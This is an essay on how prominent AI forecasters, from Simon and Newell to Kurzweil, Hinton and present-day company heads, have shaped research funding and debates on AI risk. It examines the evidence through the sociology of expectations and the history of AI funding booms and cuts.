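# How celebrated technology prophets have shaped AI investment and risk debates

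## How expectations shape technology, and who the AI prophets are

Since the 1950s a handful of scientists, writers and company founders have forecast machines that match or surpass the human mind. Some promised that these machines would cure diseases or end drudgery, others warned of dangers, at the extreme the end of humanity, and several have done both. Their forecasts have reached boardrooms, parliaments and laboratories, but it is harder to establish whether they changed what people did there. Sociologists have studied the same question about other technologies since the early 1990s.

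An AI prophet is a person whose public forecasts of a far-reaching AI future carry weight well beyond that person's own specialism. The term covers warnings as well as promises, and it doesn't imply that the forecasts are sound or unsound. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, is one of the scientists behind modern neural networks and an authority on how to train them, but legislators also listen when he gives odds on human extinction, a question for which nobody has a professional qualification.

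Four terms recur in these forecasts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most of the intellectual work a human can. Definitions vary, so a forecast of AGI by a certain year can be right on one definition and wrong on another. Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as people surviving but losing control of their affairs for good. The argument in most of the warnings is that if developers build superintelligence before they have solved alignment, the result could be an existential catastrophe.

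The main figures are:

- Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs in the 1950s and predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.
- Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, who has for decades given 2029 as the date for human-level machine intelligence and 2045 for the "singularity", when people merge with far more powerful machines.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who set out in 2000 to hasten superintelligence and came to believe that building it with anything like present methods would kill everyone.
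- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* took the case for danger to a wide readership.
- Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who called AI our biggest existential threat in 2014 and helped to found the AI company OpenAI a year later.
- Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI and shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.
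- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and in 2024 that it might be "a few thousand days" away.
- Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who has warned of catastrophe and has also suggested that AI could squeeze decades of medical progress into a few years.

Altman, Amodei and Musk run companies that sell the technology they make forecasts about. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had no product to sell, but the institutes they led depended on donors who shared their worries.

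### Looking at the future instead of into it

Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how statements about a technology's future affect what people do now. They ask what people did with a forecast, whereas people usually ask whether it came true. Brown and Michael (2003) described this shift in *A Sociology of Expectations* as a move from looking into the future to looking at it. They treat a forecast as something people use in the present to raise money, coordinate work and cope with uncertainty.

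The field owes much to the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente. In *Promising technology*, van Lente (1993) studied expectations at three levels. At the chemical company Akzo, he looked at how expectations shaped the agenda of a single research project and helped to protect it. He then traced the rise of a whole field, membrane technology. Finally, he used the worldwide race for high-definition television to study the promise of technology in general. His central claim is that promises turn into requirements at each level.

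This reversed an older view among economists of innovation, who had treated expectations as a way for firms to make decisions when they lacked information. That idea comes partly from Herbert Simon, who also forecast a computer chess champion. Van Lente came to think that engineers start by imagining a world in which the technology exists and other firms and countries take it seriously, and then work out what they should be doing. Van Lente (2012), in *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, stressed how much of this happens informally, outside official forecasting exercises.

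Scholars in the field call such statements performative, meaning that making them changes events and sometimes helps bring about what they describe. The term comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that saying "I promise to feed the cat" is itself an act. Nerlich (2017), in *Promises, promises, promises*, distinguishes two senses of "promise". In ordinary speech a promise puts its maker under an obligation, but sociologists of expectations mostly use the word to mean potential, as in "a promising field", which requires no pledge. Nerlich's example is a dispute over David Keith, a researcher on cooling the planet artificially, who had written that the method would be cheap and technically easy. A critic called that a promise. This puzzled Keith, who had made no pledge and had gone on to discuss the dangers in the same passage of his book. Both had a point, because a forecaster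 can prompt others to act without committing to anything, even in a text that is partly a warning.

Hyperbole about future technologies also seems to have intensified in advanced industrial societies, according to Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Joly and Le Renard (2021), in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises*, suggest this happened because the public came to distrust technical progress, so its promoters had to work harder to keep their role as the people who say what comes next. They offer this as a hypothesis based on four French cases.

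### How a promise becomes a requirement

Membrane technology, which filters liquids and gases through engineered barriers, is the classic case of expectations shaping a technology. In a 1998 article, Van Lente and Arie Rip used its rise to show the promise-requirement cycle, in which a promise, once accepted, becomes a target that researchers and funders must work towards.

Expectations begin to shape a technology when it gets a label. Spokespeople described "membrane technology" as a single promising field when it was still largely a way of talking. They did not have to defend the broader belief they relied on, that technology progresses and so some technology must be the next to matter. Decision-makers in firms and ministries already believed this and only had to decide which technology it was.

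Others then had to take a position, because even a firm that doubted the promise had to reckon with competitors who believed it. At conferences and in interviews, van Lente kept hearing people ask what Shell was planning, what Japan's programmes contained and how far companies in California had got. People spoke of boats they might miss and trains nobody could stop. Very little of the urgency came from a need to solve a filtration problem.

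An agenda formed as money became available, colleagues took an interest, and vague pictures of the future became specific functions that a membrane ought to perform, with projects to match. Each participant's effort gave the others evidence that the field was real. One interviewee even took van Lente's research as evidence, reasoning that membrane technology must be worth taking into account if somebody at a university was writing its history.

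Once a technology is accepted as promising, failure to deliver it counts as a fault. Society leaves engineers to choose the promising directions and holds them accountable for the choice. When a country falls behind, people ask who neglected the promise, but seldom whether it was a good one. Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, adds that when a technology fails, its promoters can blame too little money, too much legislation, or a society that was not ready. These explanations protect the promoters' credibility and support calls for more money and lighter rules.

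French maize is another small example of a forecast turning into an instruction. Joly and Le Renard report that at a meeting in Pau in December 1952, the plant geneticist Luc Alabouvette said the future of the crop in France was tied to hybrid seed, and in the next sentence said the country needed to organise its production. But it is hard to credit such talk with results. The government's postwar plan had already foreseen the area under maize rising from 300,000 to 372,000 hectares between 1948 and 1952, and Marshall Plan money was paying for American hybrid seed, so hybrid maize might well have spread whatever Alabouvette said.

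The cycle also does not always end in a working technology. *The role of overpromising in system change* compares two waves of enthusiasm for a hydrogen economy, in the 1970s and around 2000. Both times, people accepted the vision, committed to overly optimistic expectations and ended up disillusioned. Some promises may even delay action. In *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, Parandian, Rip and te Kulve (2012) studied nanotechnology in electronics and drug delivery. They found that a vague promise carried weight in policy debate, but companies held back because nobody had specified what customers would eventually want, and everyone waited for someone else to move. A promise as open-ended as AGI could lead to a similar stalemate, which is one reason not to assume that a famous forecast influenced investment.

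### Legitimacy, credibility and escalation

Joly argues in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* that a promise needs both legitimacy and credibility to win backing. It is legitimate when its audience accepts that the problem is important enough to justify giving up other options. Its credibility depends on the record and connections of the people making it and on the support of a core of specialists. Joly calls the whole arrangement a regime because it includes investments, patents, alliances and rules as well as talk.

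The two conditions conflict because, according to Joly and Le Renard, legitimacy rests on a claim of radical novelty and credibility builds on experience. Promoters often cope by telling investors and patent offices that genetic engineering is a revolution, while telling a worried public that people have been modifying plants and animals all along. An audience that hears both accounts has grounds for distrust.

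Expectations also shape technology by creating urgency. In December 2004 an American commerce official told a nanotechnology conference that the field might feed the hungry, let the blind see and the deaf hear, and that halting it would therefore be unethical. Joly reads the speech as a sign that moral duty is replacing simple faith in progress as the reason to hurry. Promoters can also make an advance look inevitable. They cite Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as if it were a law of physics, but it holds only as long as companies spend enough to sustain it. Meanwhile, alternatives that nobody funded early are no longer considered. Joly's example is agricultural research, in which work on transgenic crops locked out ecological methods, and nobody can now show which path would have been better.

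Large promises also provoke large fears. Enthusiasts for nanotechnology talked of enhancing human beings, and critics replied with "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-copying machines consume the world. Joly says the argument drew attention to the field, but on issues that had little to do with laboratory work. In his account, promoters and opponents keep each other exaggerating. AI fits this pattern only partly, because some of its best-known promoters are also among the best-known people warning about it.

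### Who believes, and who pays

Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients. In the early 1990s, new methods of gene transfer seemed to have solved the problem of rejection, and one British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Brown and Michael later interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and patient representatives, nearly all of whom looked back on those hopes as naive. One regulator recalled that the oversight committee had a transplant surgeon and no neurologist because whole-organ transplants had seemed imminent. The committee kept that makeup after the expectation faded.

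The interviewees disagreed about whether stem cells, the next promising field, would face the same obstacles as pig-organ transplants. A kidney surgeon saw no reason to expect this, since putting a pig's kidney into a person was unnatural and growing human cells was not. A biotechnology researcher in Edinburgh expected the same obstacles and attributed the pressure to hype to the search for funding. Brown and Michael explain the difference using the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough". In his scheme, people who produce knowledge are unsure of it because they see how it is made. Outsiders committed to a rival approach are also unsure. People in between, who use the knowledge without producing it, are the most confident.

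Brown and Michael explain the apparent exception of scientists who make bold promises by arguing that a scientist raising money is, for the moment, a user of the research. That describes Altman and Amodei, who run companies, better than it describes Hinton, who grew more alarmed after a lifetime in the laboratory and gave up a company post to say so. The evidence is thin, and Brown and Michael call their fieldwork a small snapshot. Their point about who bears the consequences of failed promises is stronger. Entrepreneurs gain at once from a rising share price and can move to a new field when hopes fade, while investors, patients and policymakers bear most of the longer-term failure.

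### Prophecy, charisma and shared visions

In 1948, the American sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, depositors hear that a sound bank is about to collapse, rush to withdraw their savings, and so cause the collapse. Joly argues that technologies can follow the same pattern. As more people adopt one, its makers learn, costs fall and compatible products multiply, until it really is the better choice.

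Merton also noted the reverse, now usually called the self-defeating prophecy, a forecast that fails because people acted on it. Anyone who warns of an AI catastrophe hopes to make such a forecast. If no catastrophe comes, the warning may have been wrong or it may have worked, and the prophet can always claim it worked. Promoters of a failed technology can similarly blame a shortage of funds. Either excuse may be true, but it should be accepted only with evidence that the precautions, or the missing money, made the difference.

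Merton's concepts don't explain why people believe one forecaster and ignore another. The German sociologist Max Weber identified three reasons people accept authority: tradition, legal rules, and charisma. Charismatic authority lasts only as long as followers believe that a person has exceptional gifts. AI prophets mostly have other sources of authority too, such as Hinton's Nobel Prize or Altman's position at OpenAI. Charisma becomes a more likely explanation when listeners defer to them on matters outside those credentials.

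Forecasts also differ in how many people hold them, and how firmly. "Human-level AI by 2029" is a single expectation that can be checked when the date arrives. A vanguard vision is a broader picture of the future that a small group promotes before most of society has accepted it. Stephen Hilgartner, an American scholar of science, used the term in writing about synthetic biology, and Kurzweil's merger of people and machines is an example. A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared, institutionally backed picture of a desirable future to be reached through technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea in 2009 by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Joly and Le Renard add that a promise, unlike an imaginary, always involves "future makers" who formulate it and "future takers" who are supposed to believe it. A vanguard vision becomes an imaginary when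 governments and other institutions adopt it, and by then it may be hard to say whose forecast started it.

### Telling influence from coincidence

Brown and Michael insist on separating pictures of the future from the events that follow. Three tests help in assessing any claim that a prophet changed an investment, a career or a law.

1. Did the decision follow the forecast? This is the easiest test to pass and the least informative, because prominent forecasts appear so often that almost any decision comes soon after one. It is still useful for ruling claims out. If a ministry had drafted its programme before the speech that supposedly inspired it, the speech did not inspire it.

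2. Did the decision-maker cite it? A memo, a grant document or testimony from the time is good evidence. Later recollection is weaker, since people tend to revise what they once expected to fit what happened. A citation can also be decoration, added to a choice already made. And silence proves little, because an investor may absorb an idea from colleagues without knowing where it began.

3. Could something else explain the decision? For AI the usual rivals are a striking product, cheaper computing, a competitor's move, or government policy. The test is hardest when the forecaster also runs the company that receives the money, since investors may be backing the forecast, the revenue or the person. The most telling cases are those in which the rival causes were absent or pointed the other way, and people acted on the forecast regardless.

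## How early promises won and lost government funding for AI

Governments paid for most AI research in its first thirty years. The money came in two waves, one from about 1960 and another in the 1980s, and both followed striking forecasts by prominent researchers. In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, Garvey (2018), a scholar of science and technology, argues that AI researchers rarely kept their promises but could not have funded the field without making them. The two waves show the promise-requirement cycle at work in AI, and how hard it is to separate a forecaster's influence from the other causes of the funding.

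### Four predictions at a banquet

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Operations researchers use mathematics to improve decisions such as factory schedules. Simon told them that their methods did little for a company's senior managers, whose problems are vague and often not numerical. Computers could now start on such problems, he said, by using heuristics, rules of thumb that often find an answer without guaranteeing one. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces the predictions that followed. Within ten years:

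1. a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
2. a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a computer would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

Simon and Newell, with their colleague Clifford Shaw, had written a program that found proofs of theorems in logic. Other groups had machines that played a fair game of checkers or designed small electric motors to a customer's specification. Simon warned that successful examples were still very few, but he said that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in the "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

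The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in the same journal. His *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958) opens with mock advice to would-be prophets, a "Principle of Optimism" whose rule is "Never make negative predictions." His more serious complaint, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, was that it was irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining what those words meant when applied to a machine. Simon and Newell answered that they meant exactly what people mean when they use the words about humans.

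Their *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958) also responded to the charge of sensationalism. According to Garvey, they said that responsible scientists had a duty to tell people what was coming, and that they hoped to "induce some intellectual leaders in our society" to concern themselves with it. Few forecasters say so plainly that they are trying to change what powerful people do. In a 1998 email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the predictions a highly successful exercise in futurology and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

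### Did the predictions bring in the money?

Garvey says early predictions about AI persuaded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the US Defense Department set up in 1958, to pay attention to the field and then to fund Simon, Newell and other pioneers at unprecedented levels for a decade.

The timing fits, since ARPA did not open the office that funded AI until 1962. But Garvey quotes no ARPA official who mentions the predictions, and relies on an earlier history of Cold War computing for the link. There are also strong rival explanations. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, six weeks before Simon's speech, and ARPA, which was part of the American response, would have had money for computing without the speech.

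In *There Was No "First AI Winter"*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh gives more reasons to doubt that predictions won AI its early funding. Military agencies provided about 80% of federal research money in the 1950s, and AI researchers were already receiving some of it before 1957. Simon and Newell had begun their collaboration at the RAND Corporation, which existed to support the Air Force, and the Navy paid for early work on neural networks. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, had taught at MIT, and he funded groups he knew without holding formal competitions. Most of the AI money went to MIT and Stanford. Carnegie Mellon, where Simon and Newell worked, won substantial ARPA funding only by the 1970s. If their predictions had drawn the money, one would expect Carnegie Mellon to have received it sooner.

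Haigh's account still supports a weaker version of Garvey's claim. He agrees that hype raised AI's profile with military sponsors, and that the field depended on persuading them that spectacular success was close. He sees the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a small part of the abundant Cold War funding to their own obsessions. On this reading, the forecasts helped a small, well-connected group get a share of money that already existed. Newell recalled in a 1991 interview that his group told ARPA about its plans only in general terms and then did what it thought right with the money.

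Garvey thinks the same forecasts contributed directly to public alarm about jobs. He notes that the US Labor Department listed over 800 publications on automation and related changes between 1956 and 1963, and that President Johnson set up a national commission on the subject in 1964. His view is plausible, but the number of publications can't show it, because factories were automating without AI.

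### Proposals that could not promise less

By the early 1970s ARPA was cutting back. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Garvey quotes, recalled that researchers had promised too much in their first proposals and delivered much less. When they applied again, they felt they couldn't offer less than before, "so they promised more." In Moravec's telling, ARPA officials eventually felt duped and decided to teach some people a lesson, and contracts worth two million dollars a year shrank to almost nothing.

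Moravec's account adds a step to the promise-requirement cycle. The unmet promise also sets the minimum for the next one, so the gap between what researchers have promised and what they have done grows with each grant. This puts honest applicants at a disadvantage, because a realistic proposal looks like a retreat from the previous one. Simon had also been raising expectations in public. Haigh reports that in 1960 he wrote that machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations in much less than 25 years.

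Moravec's account is a recollection from a researcher at one of the affected laboratories, and disappointment was not the only reason for the cuts. Vassilis Galanos's doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), describes the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defence authorisation act, which limited military research money to projects with a direct and apparent relationship to a military function. Congress was worried about the Pentagon's hold over universities during the Vietnam War, not about AI's record, and in 1973 it explicitly placed a similar limit on ARPA. Larry Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office in those years, recalled that his staff then stressed possible impact over theory in their AI submissions to Congress. So the law cut off open-ended research and also gave officials a reason to promise applications.

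In Britain, the link between broken promises and lost funding is easier to document. In a 1973 report for the Science Research Council, the applied mathematician James Lighthill judged AI against its own forecasts and found that "in no part of the field" had discoveries produced the major impact researchers had promised. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as its problem gets larger. British support collapsed after the report. But the broken promises were not the only motive for the cuts. Haigh says that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, and Galanos cites an Edinburgh researcher who traced the review to quarrels among the school's senior members.

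Researchers usually call the years that followed the first "AI winter", a period of low funding and low confidence. Haigh disputes the name, noting that membership of the main American special interest group for AI was 1,241 in 1973, about twice the 1969 figure, and reached 3,500 by the middle of 1978. His figures measure interest, not funding, so they don't contradict Moravec. They suggest that the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote most of the memoirs, while the rest of the field kept growing.

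### A threat in place of a promise

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's who had become a professor at Stanford, called the cuts the "end of Eden". He had a more modest kind of AI to offer, the expert system, and a new way to ask for money. An expert system is a program that applies a few hundred rules, which engineers write down after interviewing a specialist such as a chemist or a doctor.

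In October 1981, at a conference in Tokyo, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to develop computers that could reason and converse. Feigenbaum, an invited speaker, praised the project and called for international cooperation. According to Garvey, he then went home and toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn of the danger the project posed. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge was becoming a more important source of wealth than raw materials, and that Japan, which had few raw materials, therefore had to dominate computing. They saw the project as Japan's bid to become the world's leading industrial power, and argued that the United States needed a large national programme of its own.

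The book said the Japanese were unlikely to succeed fully within ten years, but that even partial success could give them the market. This made the threat much harder to dismiss than a promise, because officials who doubted it could not simply wait and see. They had to consider what would happen if they were wrong. Van Lente had found companies reasoning in a similar way about membrane technology. Feigenbaum could also point out that Americans had underestimated Japan in cars and video recorders.

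Garvey thinks the threat was empty because the project concentrated on basic research and had no plans for commercial products, let alone for dominating the world economy. The AI scientist Joseph Weizenbaum pointed out in a 1983 review of the book that Japan's supposedly alarming ambitions were nearly the same as those Simon and Newell had described as close to being achieved a quarter of a century earlier. If American researchers had been wrong about their own machines, there was little reason to panic when Japan made the same forecast.

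Several governments and companies nevertheless launched programmes. The dates below mark each programme's first public step, and the budgets come from Garvey, except in the second row.

| Programme | Where | First public step | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japan | October 1981 | $500 million over ten years |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) | United States | 1982 | Consortium of 13 companies; more than $500 million, on one account |
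| Alvey | United Kingdom | 1982 | $500 million |
| ESPRIT | European Community | December 1982 | $1.5 billion over five years |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | United States | October 1983 | $1 billion over ten years |

The MCC figure comes from *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a second column by Haigh in Communications of the ACM. He says the consortium gave the money and 400 researchers to a single project, Cyc, which tried to write down everyday knowledge in a form computers could use. The sum is so large that it may be the total for the whole consortium.

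### What Feigenbaum's campaign changed

Garvey says that MCC and Strategic Computing were responses to the book within months of its publication, and that Strategic Computing's budget then inspired ESPRIT. The dates don't support most of this. The companies behind MCC joined forces in 1982, and the committee that proposed the Alvey programme reported to the British government that year, so a book published in 1983 can't have prompted either. The European Community approved ESPRIT's pilot phase ten months before the American defence agency, by now called DARPA, published its Strategic Computing plan. Feigenbaum's lectures may have reached some of these people earlier, but Garvey offers no evidence that they did. Japan's announcement, following a decade of Japanese gains in cars and electronics, is a simpler explanation.

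The case for Feigenbaum's influence is strongest for Strategic Computing. In 1983 he testified to a congressional committee in words that closely matched the book's, and named DARPA as the nearest American equivalent to Japan's ministry. Galanos quotes the programme's historians, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who report that computer scientists called him "chicken little" while Congress treated him as a seer. When an interviewer asked years later whether the book had helped to start the programme, Feigenbaum said it had "a huge influence" because it won over congressional staff and helped to sell the project (cited in Garvey).

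An author is not the best judge of his own book's influence, but his claim to have helped sell the programme fits the other evidence better than a claim to have caused it would. According to Roland and Shiman, Robert Kahn, the DARPA official who designed Strategic Computing, sought the money for three reasons: he believed that computers would transform society, he thought that several technologies including AI were close to major advances, and Japan had announced its project. The first two would have applied without Japan. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, doubted that the Japanese effort would have the impact of Japan's cars and stereos, because so much of it concerned the Japanese language, but he saw it as a "potential political lever for attracting new money". DARPA's leaders wanted the programme anyway, and the Japanese threat helped them get it through Congress. President Reagan's military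 build-up would have helped too.

Feigenbaum had a financial interest in AI funding. He had co-founded three companies, and one of them, Teknowledge, won a DARPA contract worth almost $2 million to build general-purpose software for expert systems. This doesn't make his warning insincere, though some critics said at the time that he only wanted a larger research budget. McCorduck recalled the same accusation, and also that the book eventually sold half a million copies.

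### What happened when the promises fell due

Strategic Computing turned forecasts into engineering targets. Kahn's plan started with military applications, then worked back to the intelligent functions they needed and the computers and chips those functions needed. An earlier draft admitted that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", which nobody can schedule. The targets included a self-driving vehicle and an "empty shell", an expert system with no knowledge in it, which engineers could quickly fill for a new subject.

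By 1984 some researchers were nervous. At the annual American AI conference, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the vehicles failed, Japan gave up, the start-ups closed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter". He thought it unlikely, but by Haigh's account most of it had happened by the end of the decade. DARPA made good progress on speech recognition, but at the end of 1987 it abandoned the self-driving vehicle, and its leaders moved the money to high-performance computing. Federal budget cuts also contributed.

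Commercial expert systems had seemed to prove the promises sound. The computer maker DEC said that its own systems for configuring customers' orders saved more than $40 million a year. By 1989, however, DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain them, and few other companies could afford that. Haigh contrasts this with relational databases, which most companies now use to store their records. They too began as a bold idea whose practicality was disputed, passed through university prototypes and attracted start-ups, but they became a lasting industry. The comparison suggests that overpromising alone did not doom expert systems, and that companies would probably have forgiven it if the systems had been cheap to maintain.

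The penalties for unmet promises were uneven. Garvey notes that American computer scientists called the Japanese project a failure but rarely held the Western programmes to the same standard. He quotes a participant at a Strategic Computing conference who considered the programme already a success because "We've got the money." Alvey escaped partly because its planners avoided the term "artificial intelligence" after the Lighthill report and funded "intelligent knowledge-based systems" instead. A researcher who lived through it told Galanos that people in AI hated the name but took the money. Lighthill himself endorsed the programme because it tied the work to industry's needs.

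### What AI specialists say about promising

Between 2017 and 2019, when the next wave of enthusiasm was building, Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists based in Britain. Many said that hype could damage their work by raising hopes or fears they couldn't fulfil, and many also admitted to exaggerating somewhat to win grants. The more experienced ones still felt pressure to exaggerate, even though they knew the history of the earlier booms.

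Moravec had described researchers who trapped themselves, but several of Galanos's interviewees said the pressure came from funders. One roboticist described a psychologist who wanted to use a small desktop robot with autistic children. Colleagues warned him not to promise speech recognition, because the systems of the day did not work on children's voices. But the reviewers in his university's internal competition, who were social scientists, would not approve the proposal without it. Another researcher said that reviewers would reject a project for proposing traditional machine learning when the applicants could have written "AI". A third described scientists who advise a research council on its priorities, help word the call for proposals, and then win the money.

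Some interviewees defended bold talk. One, who had worked in AI during the Alvey years, thought it unfair to treat the founders' statements as predictions. He called them "motivational statements", which speakers make to encourage themselves and attract others, and which lose their force once qualified. He worried that politicians would again mistake such statements for predictions with deep learning, the technique behind the current boom. His description may well fit how researchers hear one another, but it fits Simon and Newell less well, since they called their statements predictions and set a deadline.

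These are anonymous accounts from one country, and people who fail to win grants have reasons to think the system rewards exaggeration. Not everyone agreed that it does. A professor who works on conversational AI said that reviewers for Britain's engineering research council punish overselling and want a concrete problem and a method. In her experience, the European Research Council wanted vision. She had never won one of its grants, because she found it very hard to be both visionary and realistic.

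## How AI forecasters gain authority

No machine has yet surpassed people at everything, so listeners can't judge those who forecast it by years of results on the same question, as they can with weather forecasters. They have to rely on other grounds for trust. Some forecasters present a curve that seems to leave no room for opinion. Some have built the technology, others are famous for different work, and many speak in ways that audiences associate with prophecy. The best-known AI prophets usually combine several of these.

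### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil derives his dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. The argument, as Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, set it out, has four steps:

1. Evolution, whether of species or of tools, uses the best methods of one stage to create the next. Progress therefore grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period instead of adding a fixed amount.
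2. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of growth itself increases.
3. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits. A new method then takes over and growth continues.
4. Technology is a continuation of biological evolution, so the acceleration is billions of years old. It won't stop at the limits of the human brain, because people will use technology to extend their own intelligence.

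Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by their speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. On a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines had used five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, so Kurzweil expected a sixth to take over when Moore's Law ended, which he predicted would happen by 2019.

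He then extends the pattern from computers to technology in general, estimating that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the first decade of this century counts as 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, the second as 40 and so on, ten decades add up to about 20,000 years, his figure for the century. Counting each decade at its starting rate gives about half as much. That difference matters far less than the assumption that the doubling will continue for a hundred years.

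An anecdote in the same essay shows how useful the curve is in an argument. A Nobel laureate on a panel had dismissed fears of self-replicating nanomachines, saying they were a hundred years off. Kurzweil accepted the laureate's estimate as a hundred years of work at the current rate, then used the doubling rule to convert it to 25 calendar years. He was defending Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted people to give up some dangerous technologies. Kurzweil disagreed with that remedy but agreed that the technologies were feasible, so the same curve supported both an optimist and a pessimist.

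### Who chooses the points

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that more points only made the trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier thought some machine from about 1901 offered better value than one from 2001. This is a good answer for computers, because anyone can look up their speed and price.

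That answer is weaker for another of Kurzweil's charts, "Countdown to Singularity", which plots the major events in the history of life and technology and shows the gaps between them shrinking. Somebody has to decide what counts as a major event. Kurzweil also combined other people's lists, which makes deliberate selection less likely, but the people who made them may share a bias because they all know the recent past in more detail than the distant past.

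Kurzweil's chart also stopped about 30 years before he published it. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) and found that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about once a week. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) reported Kurzweil's reply that he was only showing past trends and that extending them was unfair. The post agreed that he had a point, but noted that he had called the chart a countdown.

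Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, made a more basic objection on his blog The Technium. He argued that on a graph of this type the takeoff will always seem to be "just about now", whenever the graph is drawn. The horizontal axis shows years before the present on a logarithmic scale, so the stretch from 100 to 10 years ago takes up as much room as the stretch from a billion to 100 million years ago.

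Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a forecaster, doubts that the curve is exponential. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he points out that a close statistical fit doesn't show that growth is exponential, because an S-curve, which starts in almost the same way and then levels off, can fit the same past data. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he goes further and says that every natural process that grows exponentially turns out to be following an S-curve. He had collected milestones from thirteen sources, and Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* reports that he fitted them with an S-curve that peaked around 1990.

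Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but he thinks overall growth stays exponential because a new technology starts to climb as the old one flattens. The two men therefore disagree about whether a replacement will always arrive in time. Computing has made five such transitions, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee a sixth.

Modis later compared the two curves using twenty more years of data in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The exponential implied major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. His S-curve put the next milestone at around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields. But here Modis decided what counted as a milestone, and a defender of Kurzweil could nominate the smartphone or deep learning.

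Kurzweil also narrows his claim when critics press him. In the 2001 essay, he says that the overall rate of technical progress is doubling. In his reply to Lanier, he limits exponential growth to the processing and movement of information, and says that transport has levelled off because communication now meets much of the need for it. Even *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a sympathetic assessment on the forum LessWrong, found that his examples looked cherry-picked and that many technologies do not follow his law.

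Kurzweil's narrower claim, about computing, is easier to defend, but it gives less support to his dates for human-level AI, because faster computers don't by themselves supply the software. For the software, he relied on scientists reverse-engineering the human brain, a judgement about neuroscience that he could not read off a chart. He can also point to his record of predictions, though IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* found it hard to score.

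### Having built the technology

Kurzweil connects the law with his experience as an inventor. He told Edge that he began modelling trends because an invention has to make sense in the world that exists when it is finished, which may be several years after work on it began.

People who train AI models have a stronger claim to be heard because they see systems that outsiders can't examine. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

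In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, Gilman (2026) attributes the attention the warning received partly to these credentials but mainly to the public support of two serving Anthropic researchers. One of them, Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, put the odds of extinction this decade above ten per cent. Gilman's explanation is an impression, but a plausible one. Several people had left AI companies with similar warnings in the previous two years, so credentials alone can't explain why this warning drew more attention.

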